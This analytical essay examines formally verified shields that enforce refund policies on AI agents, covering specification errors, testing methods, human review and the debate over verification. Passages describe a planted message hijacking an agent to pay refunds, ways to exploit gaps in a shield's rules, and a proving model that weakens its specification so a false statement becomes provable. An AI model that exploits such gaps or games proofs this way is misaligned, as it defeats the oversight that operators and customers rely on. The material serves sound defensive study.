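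There is less published evidence for agent policies. He and colleagues formalized the airline and retail policies of a customer-service benchmark in 24 and 33 formulas, respectively. Each domain took them a few hours, which they spent mostly on reading the policy and checking the model's draft. They corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, but they don't say how many. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) turned documents such as the EU AI Act and a US health-privacy rule into structured rules. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini covered 93% of the passages in which human annotators had found rules, but the conditions it wrote scored only 0.44 for similarity to the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may be wording. Adding a second model to criticize and repair the rules did not raise the score, which was then 0.43.

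### Checks of syntax, contradictions and vacuity

The checks that take the least effort, such as those in Mondl and colleagues' first critic, need no knowledge of the policy. Datla and colleagues find contradictions by encoding the extracted rules as logical constraints and having a solver search for situations in which one rule requires what another forbids. The same kind of search can find vacuous rules, which make the shield far too loose or far too strict. These checks can therefore catch errors of both kinds, but only extreme ones.

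*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a checker in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks that also reports variables no rule uses. This would catch two of the five wrong versions of the refund rules, if someone had declared the events independently of the rules. If the translator drops the approval rule, no rule uses *approve*, and if the translator drops the exception for cancelled flights, no rule uses *cancelled*. The other three versions pass because they use every name, contain no contradictions and can block something.

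Passing automated checks is weak evidence that a translation is correct. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's single-prompt experiment, all 77 pieces of code compiled, and 84% also passed a checker for style and common errors. Only 74% passed these checks and two simple tests, and even together these don't fully compare the code with the English rule.

### Tests written by people and tests generated by a solver

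A test pairs a history with the verdict that the policy requires. The specification is too loose if the shield allows a call that the policy forbids, and too strict if the shield blocks a call that the policy permits. Which kind of error testing finds therefore depends on which tests people write. An airline worried about fraud may write twenty histories that should end in a block and only two that should end in a payment, and then discover the missing exception for cancelled flights only when customers complain.

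People also tend to test the cases they thought of when they wrote the rule. A tester will probably try a $350 refund without approval, but may never try one that a baggage clerk approved.

Tests are much less useful when they come from the same source as the rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system generates its tests from the same extracted parts as its code. If the extraction step drops "for their team", the condition is missing from both the code and the test, so the test passes. The authors therefore plan to have another model or people produce the tests separately.

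A solver can reverse the procedure by constructing a history from the formal specification, along with the specification's verdict on it. A person then decides whether the verdict matches the policy. For the refund rules, a reviewer could ask for an allowed payment above $200 without a supervisor's approval. With the correct formula, the solver can only return payments on cancelled flights. If the threshold is mistakenly 2000, it can return a $1,900 refund on a flight that departed as planned, and the reviewer will see that something is wrong. Adding "and the flight was not cancelled" to the request makes the result even clearer, because the solver can then prove that the correct formula allows no such history.

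This method can find errors in both directions, including cases nobody had imagined, but it can only vary what the specification represents. In the version where any employee can approve a refund, the solver produces a history containing *approve*. Because the specification doesn't distinguish between employees, the history doesn't show who approved the refund, and the reviewer naturally assumes it was a supervisor.

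### Mutation tests

A mutation test measures how good the other tests are. The tester deliberately adds a mistake to the specification, such as changing ≤ to ≥ or deleting an exception, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, no test covers that part of the rule. Mistakes that loosen the rule show whether the suite contains enough histories that should end in a blocked action, and mistakes that tighten it show whether there are enough that should end in a permitted one.

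*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) did something similar with a policy for agents' tools. The complete policy judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but accuracy fell substantially when the rules about combinations of tools and about mismatches between a tool's declared and observed effects were removed. The scenarios therefore tested those rules, so the perfect score is some evidence that the rules were right.

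Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 mutated cloud policies with their originals and found that 302 were looser, 48 were stricter and 126 were equivalent. The other 70 either allowed some new requests and refused some old ones, or exceeded the solver's time limit. No test can detect an equivalent mutation, so a team has to exclude these before scoring its tests. Looser policies outnumbered stricter ones partly because the researchers had already excluded 41 policies that allowed nothing. Still, the result suggests that small mistakes in this kind of policy more often allow too much access than too little.

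Changing the source text instead of the specification tests the translation. Datla and colleagues generate small variations of a clause to see whether the extracted rule changes as it should, for instance when the clause's polarity changes. The airline could change $200 to $300 in its policy and translate it again. If the new formula is identical to the old one, the formula doesn't capture the threshold. Unlike mutating the specification, this can reveal a clause that the translator omitted, whether the omission makes the specification too strict or too permissive.

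### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, step by step

Amazon's service for checking a chatbot's answers combines several of these methods. An and colleagues describe how it turns a policy document into logic.

The service splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that can be formalized and writes variables, data types and rules for a solver. If the result contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

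Next, the service combines the passages into one policy model. Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so the service compares the variables' descriptions numerically and merges variables that are close in meaning. It also renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning, and removes duplicate rules. Merging the wrong variables could create a translation error, for instance by treating a supervisor's approval and any employee's approval as the same thing.

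The customer can then choose to vet the policy model. The customer sees warnings about unused variables and contradictory rules, and can read the rules as logic or as structured English generated from fixed templates. The customer can also write test questions with expected verdicts, have the solver generate test cases, and ask a language model to repair the policy model. Reading every rule gives the strongest assurance but becomes laborious when the policy model is large. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

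When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. "Your flight was cancelled, so your $350 refund needs no approval" has the cancellation and the amount as premises and the absence of an approval requirement as its conclusion. The solver compares the three translations by meaning, so different ways of writing the same formula count as agreement:

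> confidence in (P, C) = share of the translations that imply P → C without contradicting P

By default, all three must agree; otherwise, the service reports the translation as ambiguous. If they agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy model M. The verdict is VALID when M ∧ P ⊨ C, meaning that C follows logically from M and P together.

Agreement among the three models concerns only how they translated the answer. All three translations go to the same policy model, which the service derived from the document once, so their agreement cannot reveal a mistyped threshold in that policy model.

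### What several hours of vetting achieved

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to measure the effect of vetting. They formalized the policy automatically, had people revise the result over several person-hours, and tested both versions on 62 items. Some items were statements from the policy, and the rest were questions and answers written by a language model or by three people. The answer deserved approval in 44 items and did not in the other 18.

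| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the system approves. Soundness here means one minus the share of all 62 items that were wrongly approved, so it is high for any system that seldom approves anything. Its rise from 96.8% to 100% reflects two fewer wrong approvals. Even if the 18 wrong answers were a random sample, approving none of them would be compatible with a true rate of wrongly approving such answers of up to about 15%. The improvement in recall is based on nine additional answers.

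The people who revised the policy model also ran some of the tests during vetting. They held out only about a third, and the paper reports no separate result for that third. The study is good evidence that vetting finds real errors in an automatic translation of an airline's policy, but weak evidence of how many remain.

One of those errors shows how exceptions get lost. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Further on it lists special circumstances in which they do, and denied boarding is one of them. The automatic translation turned both passages into rules without exceptions:

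> flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel → no refund
>
> passenger was denied boarding → refund

These rules conflict only for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that left without them. A solver that only checks whether all the rules can be true together finds no problem, because it can choose a passenger who travelled. A test question about a passenger left behind in this way exposed the error. The service returned IMPOSSIBLE, meaning that the facts in the question contradicted the policy model, and named the two rules. The authors report that such verdicts consistently pointed to subtle inconsistencies between rules, which often arose because an exception was in a different section from the rule it limits.

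Other problems needed a decision rather than a correction. The policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Comparing the rules with the text can't settle that, so someone who knows what the airline intended has to decide.

### Agreement among translations and errors they share

Comparing several translations of the policy itself would address the weakness in Amazon's design. Saha and colleagues do this by turning each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts the histories the formula allows. They then compute histories that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. A language model judges whether the English text permits each history, and the language models that wrote the candidates revise their formulas accordingly. A disagreement can expose a formula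 that allows too much or too little, and judging one concrete history is easier than judging a whole formula.

The method produces nothing to examine when all the translations contain the same mistake. If three translators each misread 10% of clauses independently, all three misread the same clause only once in a thousand. Suppose instead that one clause in twenty is so misleading that each translator misreads it 90% of the time, and that each misreads just under 6% of the others. The average error rate is still 10%, but all three now misread the same clause about 3.7% of the time, nearly forty times as often. They may not all make the same mistake, but a misleading phrase tends to mislead everyone in the same way.

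Such clauses are likely because language models learn from much of the same text and tend to resolve an ambiguity in the most common way. They also receive the same policy document, so they all lack whatever the managers left out of it, and the same list of events, so none can express a distinction that the list lacks. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with the empty word, described earlier, all ten translations into one notation gave the same answer to a question that the text left open.

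Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all their models can produce the same wrong formula. They accept this risk because they found it much less likely than all the models being right, but they give no rate. Their comparison is also the wrong one for a safety argument, which depends on how often unanimous translations are wrong.

The benchmark results of An and colleagues give a rough estimate for a related task. In 558 decisions about answers that did not deserve approval, a single language model acting as judge approved 35. Requiring three judging calls to agree reduced this only to 30. If the calls had erred independently at the single judge's rate, fewer than one unanimous wrong approval would be expected, so their errors were almost entirely shared.

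Redundant translation did better in the same benchmark, reducing wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in those 558 decisions, but recall fell sharply. If the models' errors were independent, we would again expect fewer than one wrong approval. Agreement among all three models is therefore far weaker evidence than their separate error rates would suggest. Not all ten wrong approvals reflect shared mistakes in translating the answers, though, because the system relied on unvetted policy models, and an error in a policy model affects every translation.

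### How well people read formal rules

Most of these methods end with a person deciding whether a rule or test case is right. Evidence suggests that people do this poorly with formal rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for a robot team playing capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

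People tended to make the more dangerous error, which was to approve faulty rules. They usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win, but when the rules permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than not. The paper calls this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept the specification as valid. A reviewer with this bias will especially overlook rules that permit too much, because such rules look like they work.

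Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly, and participants who had it tended to be overconfident. Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference. This gives reason to doubt that managers can reliably approve a specification in structured English, but the evidence is not conclusive, because most participants were not experts and none was reading rules for a job they knew well, as an airline's refund manager would be.

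Siu and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often reasoned from everyday habits instead of logic, especially when the rules mentioned real things. Names such as *approve* and *confirm* can lead to the same mistake, because a reader assumes the usual meaning without checking which events the code counts.

People do much better when software shows them what the rules allow. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, which converts a cloud access policy into an automaton and extracts an exact description of the files and other resources the policy allows access to. This description can run to thousands of characters, so a language model shortens it. The program then measures how much the short and exact versions overlap, up to a maximum length, and discards the short one if the overlap is below a threshold the user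 sets.

In the PolicySummarizer user study, 41 people with some experience of cloud systems reviewed two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. When they read the raw policies, 16 (39%) recognized that the new version had removed no access. With PolicySummarizer, 38 (93%) did. In another task, the number who could list everything an overly broad policy exposed rose from 25 to 41 with the tool.

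Everyone did each task first without the tool and then with it, so practice may explain part of the gain. The authors estimate that practice alone would have brought at most 28 or 29 people to the right answer on the hardest sub-task. The study also used only two scenarios, and the tool came close to stating the answer. The study is persuasive on the narrower point that people should review the consequences of a specification rather than its text. A list of what the shield allows helps them find under-restrictive errors, because an unexpected entry stands out. Over-restrictive errors are harder to see in such a list, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

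### Running the shield without enforcement

Before letting the shield block anything, a company can run it alongside the agent and record the calls it would have blocked. This tests the shield on real requests instead of imagined ones. It works well for finding over-restrictive errors, because the recorded blocks form a short list and staff can check each one against the policy.

He and colleagues illustrate this procedure in their baseline runs, although testing their specifications was not their aim. They ran agents without a shield and scored the results against the formal rules. With GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, they recorded 29 violations. The agent completed 24 tasks with the intended result, but they still recorded a violation in seven of these. Those seven deserve a reviewer's attention first, because either the agent reached the right result by a forbidden route, such as skipping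 a required check, or the specification forbids something that the policy allows.

As the false alarms in Hua and colleagues' insurance study showed, checking rules against logs can also expose ambiguities in the policy itself.

Under-restrictive errors don't leave the same kind of record, because the shield logs a wrongly allowed call as an ordinary permitted one. To find them, somebody has to review a sample of the permitted calls or compare them with an independent record, such as refunds that the finance department later disputed. Suppose the shield wrongly allows one refund in a thousand. A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen refunds then has about a 26% chance of finding a wrongly allowed one. If the error only matters when someone exploits it, the trial period may contain no examples, because the people who would exploit it have not yet found it.

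## The argument that verification only moves trust into the specification

Translation errors survive checking, and the proof cannot find them. Skeptics conclude that verification does not free the airline from having to trust something, but only moves its trust from the shield's code to the shield's rules. Written out for a shield, the argument has five premises:

1. The proof covers the formal specification and nothing beyond it.
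2. No proof can connect a formal text to an informal one.
3. The errors left in the specification matter at least as much as those the proof removes.
4. People cannot check the specification much better than they could check the system.
5. The word "verified" reduces other scrutiny.

The conclusion is that the proof adds little assurance. This can mean the proof is worthless, or only that its assurance can never exceed the credibility of the specification. The second, weaker claim depends on far fewer of the premises.

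### From program proofs to AI safety

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the classic statement of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which brings errors to light. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody reads them, so they never earn this trust. They also argued that because requirements start out informal and a program is formal, somebody has to translate one into the other, and that step is itself informal.

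The complaint about unread proofs is much weaker now, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof like LeanGuard's, so the proof's length hardly matters. The point about the informal step from policy to specification still applies in full, because the kernel doesn't take the usage policy as input and so can't check the translation.

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed with the skeptics' conclusion but not with their reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he objected that a community can accept an invalid proof and ignore a valid one. He argued instead that deduction applies to abstract objects such as algorithms, whereas a running program is a physical process whose behavior only observation can establish. He accepted proofs that are relative to assumptions about the machine. Fetzer's gap between the program and the hardware is not the one that matters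 most here, because a shield with 2000 in rule 2 goes wrong even on perfect hardware.

The argument reached AI safety through two proposals. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called for mathematical proofs that powerful AI systems and the machines around them are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Critics answered that nobody has exact rules or complete data for a human body or a city, so any such proof would concern a rough approximation of the world. Defenders replied that they had narrower targets, such as DNA synthesizers proven not to make certain pathogens. They added that tests cannot rule out the rare case an attacker will look for.

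The critics replied that engineers' rules for building bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still succeed. Refund rules have the same weakness when a customer, or an agent hijacked by a hostile message, searches for sequences of actions that the rules allow but the airline would forbid.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, makes the most direct version of the argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial gap between each level and the next. He thinks a proof based on a world model and a safety specification leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches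 the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He still favors verifying ordinary software, and his objection is mainly to exaggerated claims.

Some of these objections do not apply to a shield. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can verify a language model's weights, but LeanGuard's theorem does not mention the model. The critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world precisely enough, but the refund rules depend mostly on entries in the airline's own database. The remaining difficulty is the policy text.

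### The proof covers only the specification

This premise is close to true by definition. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an essay from the company Runtime Verification, makes the same point about proofs written by AI. The premise still holds when designers prove things about the specification itself, as when a solver shows that it never allows a large refund without approval on a flight that operated. Somebody had to think of that property and write it down formally, which makes it a further piece of specification.

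A good proof can leave some things uncovered, as the history of WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, shows. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both sides know the shared secret and to give them a fresh encryption key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the party it believes it is talking to.

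Twelve years later Vanhoef and Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). Their attack uses the way the laptop starts to encrypt:

1. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, which must never repeat under the same key.
2. The laptop sends the fourth message to confirm, and an attacker between the two sides blocks it.
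3. The access point assumes that a message was lost and sends the third one again, as the standard requires.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and sets the counter back to its starting value.

The next packets reuse counter values, so the laptop encrypts two different packets with the same stream of key material. An attacker who can guess the content of one packet can work out the other.

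The attacker never learned the key and never impersonated either side during the handshake, so both 2005 theorems are still true. The proof had no event for installing a key, so nobody could state in it the requirement that a laptop install each key only once. The refund formula would have a similar gap if another tool let the agent change the bank account that receives a confirmed refund. The shield would correctly find a confirmation for refund 17 even if the money was going to a thief's account.

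The case also shows that a specification can be improved. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models key installation and proves that the corrected protocol resists these attacks. That proof is also limited to its specification, but the specification now includes the step that the 2017 attacks exploited.

### No proof connects a formal text to an informal one

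One way around this premise would be to abolish the informal text. In *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography*, Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues observe that cryptographic standards are written in semi-formal English, formulas and pseudocode, which often do not suit proofs. They investigate whether formal specification languages could give stronger links. An airline could declare that its Lean rules are the policy. Then F = P by definition, and the mistyped threshold becomes the official limit. The managers would still say that they had meant $200, so the informal step would then be between their intention and the rules.

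The premise is therefore true, but it concerns only proofs, and people have other evidence about whether two texts agree. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the Lean specification has the same loops in the same order as the NIST standard, so a cryptographer can compare the two line by line. The specification also runs, so the team can test it on inputs with published correct outputs. An airline can also arrange its rules in the order of its policy, but it has no pseudocode to copy and no published list of correct verdicts to test against.

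### Two wrong formulas in libcrux

Even a precise standard can be copied incorrectly. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptography library in Rust, and verifies many of its modules. On February 5, 2026, the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related packages. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked the firm's account, closed its proposed fixes, and merged them a few days later under the name of Cryspen's chief executive.

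Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules and that everything else needs review and testing. He acknowledged two recent bugs outside those modules and wrote that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He added that he would be very interested in a bug that verification should have caught, and Symbolic Software posted three such bugs the same day.

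Two of them were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 into d bits. Decompression turns such a d-bit number y back into roughly the original:

> Standard: ⌊ (3329 · y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d ⌋
>
> libcrux specification: ⌊ (3329 · y + 1664) / 2^d ⌋

The brackets mean "round down". Adding half the divisor before dividing makes the result round to the nearest whole number, and half of 2^d is 2^(d−1). The author had used 1664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, in both formulas, but it belongs only in the one for compression, which divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software says that the two disagree on every input for all five sizes it lists. They do for four of the sizes, but for 11-bit numbers they disagree on 640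 of the 2,048 inputs.

The other specification error is a missing step in encryption. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them into another representation, much as a Fourier transform turns a sound into frequencies. Encryption has to convert each product back before adding anything to it, but the specification included this step in only one of the two places that need it. The third report concerned a proof rather than the specification. A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

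In both specification errors, the Rust code was right and the specification gave a different formula. A proof that the two matched would have failed, and the failure would have led someone to look for the cause. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The errors survived for a year and a half because Cryspen's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Meanwhile, the project's status page listed the encryption module as verified.

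Bhargavan's text does not mention these errors, but he concedes the general point. In nine years of work on HACL*, an older library, the team twice found errors in the specifications it was verifying against. He also describes libcrux as a young pre-release library whose documentation Cryspen had begun to revise. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the affair, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in its latest version. Four are in specifications or proofs, including a wrong multiplication rule for a signature scheme, and nine are in unverified code.

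Symbolic Software is right about the formulas, as anyone can confirm by working through them. Cryspen can fairly say that none of the three was a fault in running code. The case shows that a careful expert can mistranslate a standard much more exact than any refund policy, but not that specification errors do more damage than coding errors.

A shield lacks a check that libcrux has. Libcrux has both a specification of the algorithm and Rust code that implements it, and proving that the two match can expose an error in either. LeanGuard has only one version of the refund rules, so a mistyped threshold cannot make a proof fail.

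### Whether the remaining errors matter more

Engineers have long found that many dangerous faults begin in the requirements. Lutz, in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), examined 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Hardly any were mistakes inside a single module. Of the safety-related errors in which software performed the wrong function, she traced 62% on Voyager and 79% on Galileo to people failing to recognize or understand a requirement.

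The UK Health and Safety Executive reached a similar result for factories and plants. Its book *Out of Control* analyzed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each a primary cause. Specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, operation and maintenance for 15%, design and implementation for 15%, and installation for 6%. The incidents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, with only 34 of them the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 27% to 62%.

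These shares support the premise for the systems they describe, but they do not carry over to agents, because the share of requirements errors depends on which errors people have already fixed. Removing coding errors raises that share even if the number of requirements errors stays the same. Lutz counted errors found in integration and system testing, after the programmers had tested their own modules.

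Both studies also use "requirements" and "specification" more broadly than this report does. In this report's terms, an engineer who overlooks a hazard has written a bad policy, and a translator who copies that policy exactly makes no mistake. An unknown part of the 44% therefore concerns P itself rather than the difference between F and P. However, those engineers did not have a language model draft their specifications, so the studies don't measure the errors one might introduce.

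Unlike a spacecraft's control program, an agent may ignore its instructions. Even an unproved shield would block most of the violations that He and colleagues recorded without one, so the proof can't be credited with preventing those. The proof removes only the chance that the shield's own code misapplies its rules. The premise compares that chance with the chance that the rules are wrong, but neither Lutz's figures nor the Health and Safety Executive's measure how often a shield's code misapplies its rules.

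### Whether people can check the specification any better

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected the specifications of real programs to be about as long and intricate as the programs. If so, a reviewer gains nothing by reading one instead of the other. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, accepts that writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought but says it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. The Ethereum Foundation says verification aims to reduce what people must trust to a short list of components they can examine closely.

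Some of these lists are long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of what the processor's instructions do. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to review it, and the 250 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't show how much reviewing people are spared. The fair comparison is between the specification and the system that people would otherwise have to examine.

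For a shield, whether the premise holds depends on which system is meant. It is plainly false if the system is the agent, because people can read LeanGuard's few hundred lines of rules, but nobody can learn when a language model will pay a refund by reading its billions of numbers. The premise is more plausible if the system is the evaluator. An evaluator for ONCE, PREVIOUS and SINCE is a modest program, and testers can compare its output with a clear definition. Whether a rule expresses what a manager meant is harder to check, as the results of Siu and colleagues suggest.

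The premise also assumes that people check the rules by reading them. A reviewer can instead judge histories produced by a solver, which only requires knowing the airline's policy. People can therefore check the rules better than the studies of reading suggest, at least for distinctions that the rules contain.

### What the word "verified" does to scrutiny

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" from a machine. They wrote that the programmer then knows the program is formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it is, or what happens outside its working limits. The message still looks like a stamp of approval. Dantas and colleagues see the same danger of false assurance when rules for agents are mistranslated.

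The libcrux status page, for example, told readers that people and machines had checked something that they had not. Kobeissi calls the gap between such claims and what the proofs cover "verification theatre". The paper compares libcrux with a verified library from Amazon Web Services and finds the same types of failure in both. Projects can manage these failures by documenting the scope, running the proofs automatically and telling users where the verified part ends, and the two differ in how they do this. The harm comes from how people describe and maintain a proof, so an airline can avoid it.

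Bhargavan predicts the opposite, that proofs will let testers and reviewers concentrate on the parts without proofs. For a shield, this would mean that staff stop testing the evaluator and spend their time on the rules. That plan is sensible for a team that knows the rules are unproved, but a manager who has only heard that the shield is verified may not know that the rules still need checking.

There is little evidence about which of these happens. The flaw in WPA2 went unpublished for twelve years after the proof, but flaws in protocols without proofs can also stay hidden for a long time. Nobody seems to have compared how hard people look at the same system with and without the label. Some experienced readers have become more suspicious of the label. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but reports that hearing a system described as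 formally verified does not fill him with confidence, because people mean so many different things by the term.

### Which premises each conclusion needs

A little arithmetic separates the two conclusions. Let q be the probability that the specification allows nothing the policy forbids (F ⊆ P), and let e be the probability that an unproved shield fails to enforce its specification. Suppose that the two are independent and that the proof's other assumptions hold. The airline's argument for compliance has two links, and the probability that both hold is:

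> Without the proof: q · (1 − e)
>
> With the proof: q
>
> Gain from the proof: q · e

The weak conclusion, in the second line, is that the argument can be no more credible than the claim that the specification is right. It follows from the first premise alone, which is that the proof covers only the specification. The premise about formal and informal texts adds that no further proof can make that claim certain, so the limit is permanent. Both premises survive their objections, and the weak conclusion is correct.

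The strong conclusion requires the gain to be zero, which happens only if the specification is certainly wrong (q = 0) or the unproved shield certainly works (e = 0). Showing that specification errors matter at least as much as the errors the proof removes does not establish either condition. Suppose the specification and its enforcement each have a 5% chance of being faulty. Both kinds of error then matter equally, yet the proof cuts the total doubt from 9.75% to 5%. To argue that the gain is negligible, a skeptic has to show that enforcement errors are rare to begin with, or so much rarer than specification errors that removing them hardly changes the total. The difficulty of checking specifications matters because it keeps the specification's share of the doubt high.

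Those premises can make the gain small, but only the effect of the label could make it negative. If the label makes people less careful and the probability of a correct specification falls from q to q′, the proof does harm when q′ is below q · (1 − e). With the same 5% figures, the probability would have to fall from 95% to below 90.25%. That could conceivably happen if managers skip a review that would have caught the mistyped threshold. Since the airline can have both the proof and the review, this would be a reason to insist on the review.

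### Whether cheap proofs strengthen the argument

Until recently, verification took too much work for most projects to face this question. Kleppmann notes that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI coding, because agents write programs that nobody fully understands and also make the proofs easier.

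Verified Garbage (2026) describes a cryptography library written entirely by language models. The models could optimize the assembly code freely because a proof must accompany every change. Only the specifications of the algorithms and processors need human review, and language models wrote the first drafts of those too. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

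The skeptics' conclusion doesn't follow, because a proof can increase the specification's share of the doubt while reducing the total. In the example with two 5% risks, the proof raises that share from about half to all, but total doubt falls by almost half. If the proof takes fewer resources, q · e stays the same and the reduction is easier to justify.

Proofs generated by a model do strengthen the argument, because they give much less indirect evidence that somebody thought hard about the specification. Experts who spent years on a proof by hand had to keep returning to the specification, and some of them found errors in it, as the HACL* team did. A model can produce a proof overnight without anyone going through that process.

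The model may even damage the specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. In their example, from a study of autoformalization, a model had to formalize a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. A refund rule whose condition can never be true could be proved just as easily. The remedy is to settle the specification before the proving starts and keep the prover from editing it. Chaudhuri and colleagues do this by accepting a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification.

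Cheaper proofs make less difference to a shield like LeanGuard than to software in general, because its soundness theorem already holds for every policy. An airline that rewrites its refund rules needs no new proof of the evaluator, but it does need a new translation, and someone who knows what the airline meant still has to check that translation.

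## The argument that a relative guarantee still removes ways of failing

If the translator forgets the approval rule, the shield still blocks every unconfirmed refund. Defenders of relative guarantees start from cases like this one. They accept that no proof covers the step from usage policy to formal specification, but they compare the shielded agent with the same agent unshielded, rather than with a perfect system. Their argument has four premises:

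1. Without a shield, the agent may take any action that the policy forbids.
2. With a shield whose assumptions hold, the agent can take only the forbidden actions in the wrongly allowed set.
3. That set is usually much smaller than the set of everything the policy forbids.
4. People can read, test and correct a specification, but they cannot do this with a model's dispositions.

They conclude that even a flawed specification gives real assurance.

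People who apply formal methods to AI security often hold a modest version of this view. They treat a verified component as a slice of Swiss cheese, a layer that has holes but still helps because an accident happens only when the holes in several layers line up. They are most confident about specifications of pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs, and they expect formal specifications of human values to fail under pressure. A refund rule lies between the two, because it is short and mostly concerns database entries but stands in for what the managers want.

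Most of this benefit comes from the shield itself. The proof justifies the word "only" in the second premise by ruling out forbidden payments that an error in the evaluator would let through.

### A shield that lacks the approval rule

Suppose an agent without a shield handles 10,000 refund requests and breaks the policy 200 times. In 150 cases it pays without the customer's confirmation, and in the other 50 it pays a large refund without approval. The airline then installs a shield that checks only pay(r) → ONCE confirm(r). If the agent behaves as before, the shield blocks the 150 unconfirmed payments and lets the other 50 through. Breaches fall from 2% of requests to 0.5%, even though the translator left out the approval rule.

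Let g be the share of the unshielded agent's breaches that lie in the wrongly allowed set, here 50/200 or 0.25. If the agent's behavior stays the same, the shield reduces breaches by a fraction of 1 − g.

However, a refusal may well change what the agent or a thief does next. An honest agent may ask the customer, get the confirmation and pay correctly, which removes the breach. But suppose a thief who controls a customer's account plants a message telling the agent to pay out $190 without asking anyone, and the shield blocks the payment. The thief can then log in, request $1,900 instead and confirm it. Only a supervisor could still stop that payment, and the shield doesn't require a supervisor's approval.

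Let V be the number of breaches without the shield, and let s be the average number of new breaches through the gap that follow each blocked breach. Then:

> Breaches with the shield = V · [ g + s · (1 − g) ]
>
> Reduction = (1 − g) · (1 − s)

| What follows the 150 blocked breaches | Breaches that remain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (s = 0) | 50 | 75% |
| One in five returns through the gap (s = 0.2) | 80 | 60% |
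| Half return through the gap (s = 0.5) | 125 | 37.5% |
| All return through the gap (s = 1) | 200 | 0% |
| Each leads to two breaches through the gap (s = 2) | 350 | −75% |

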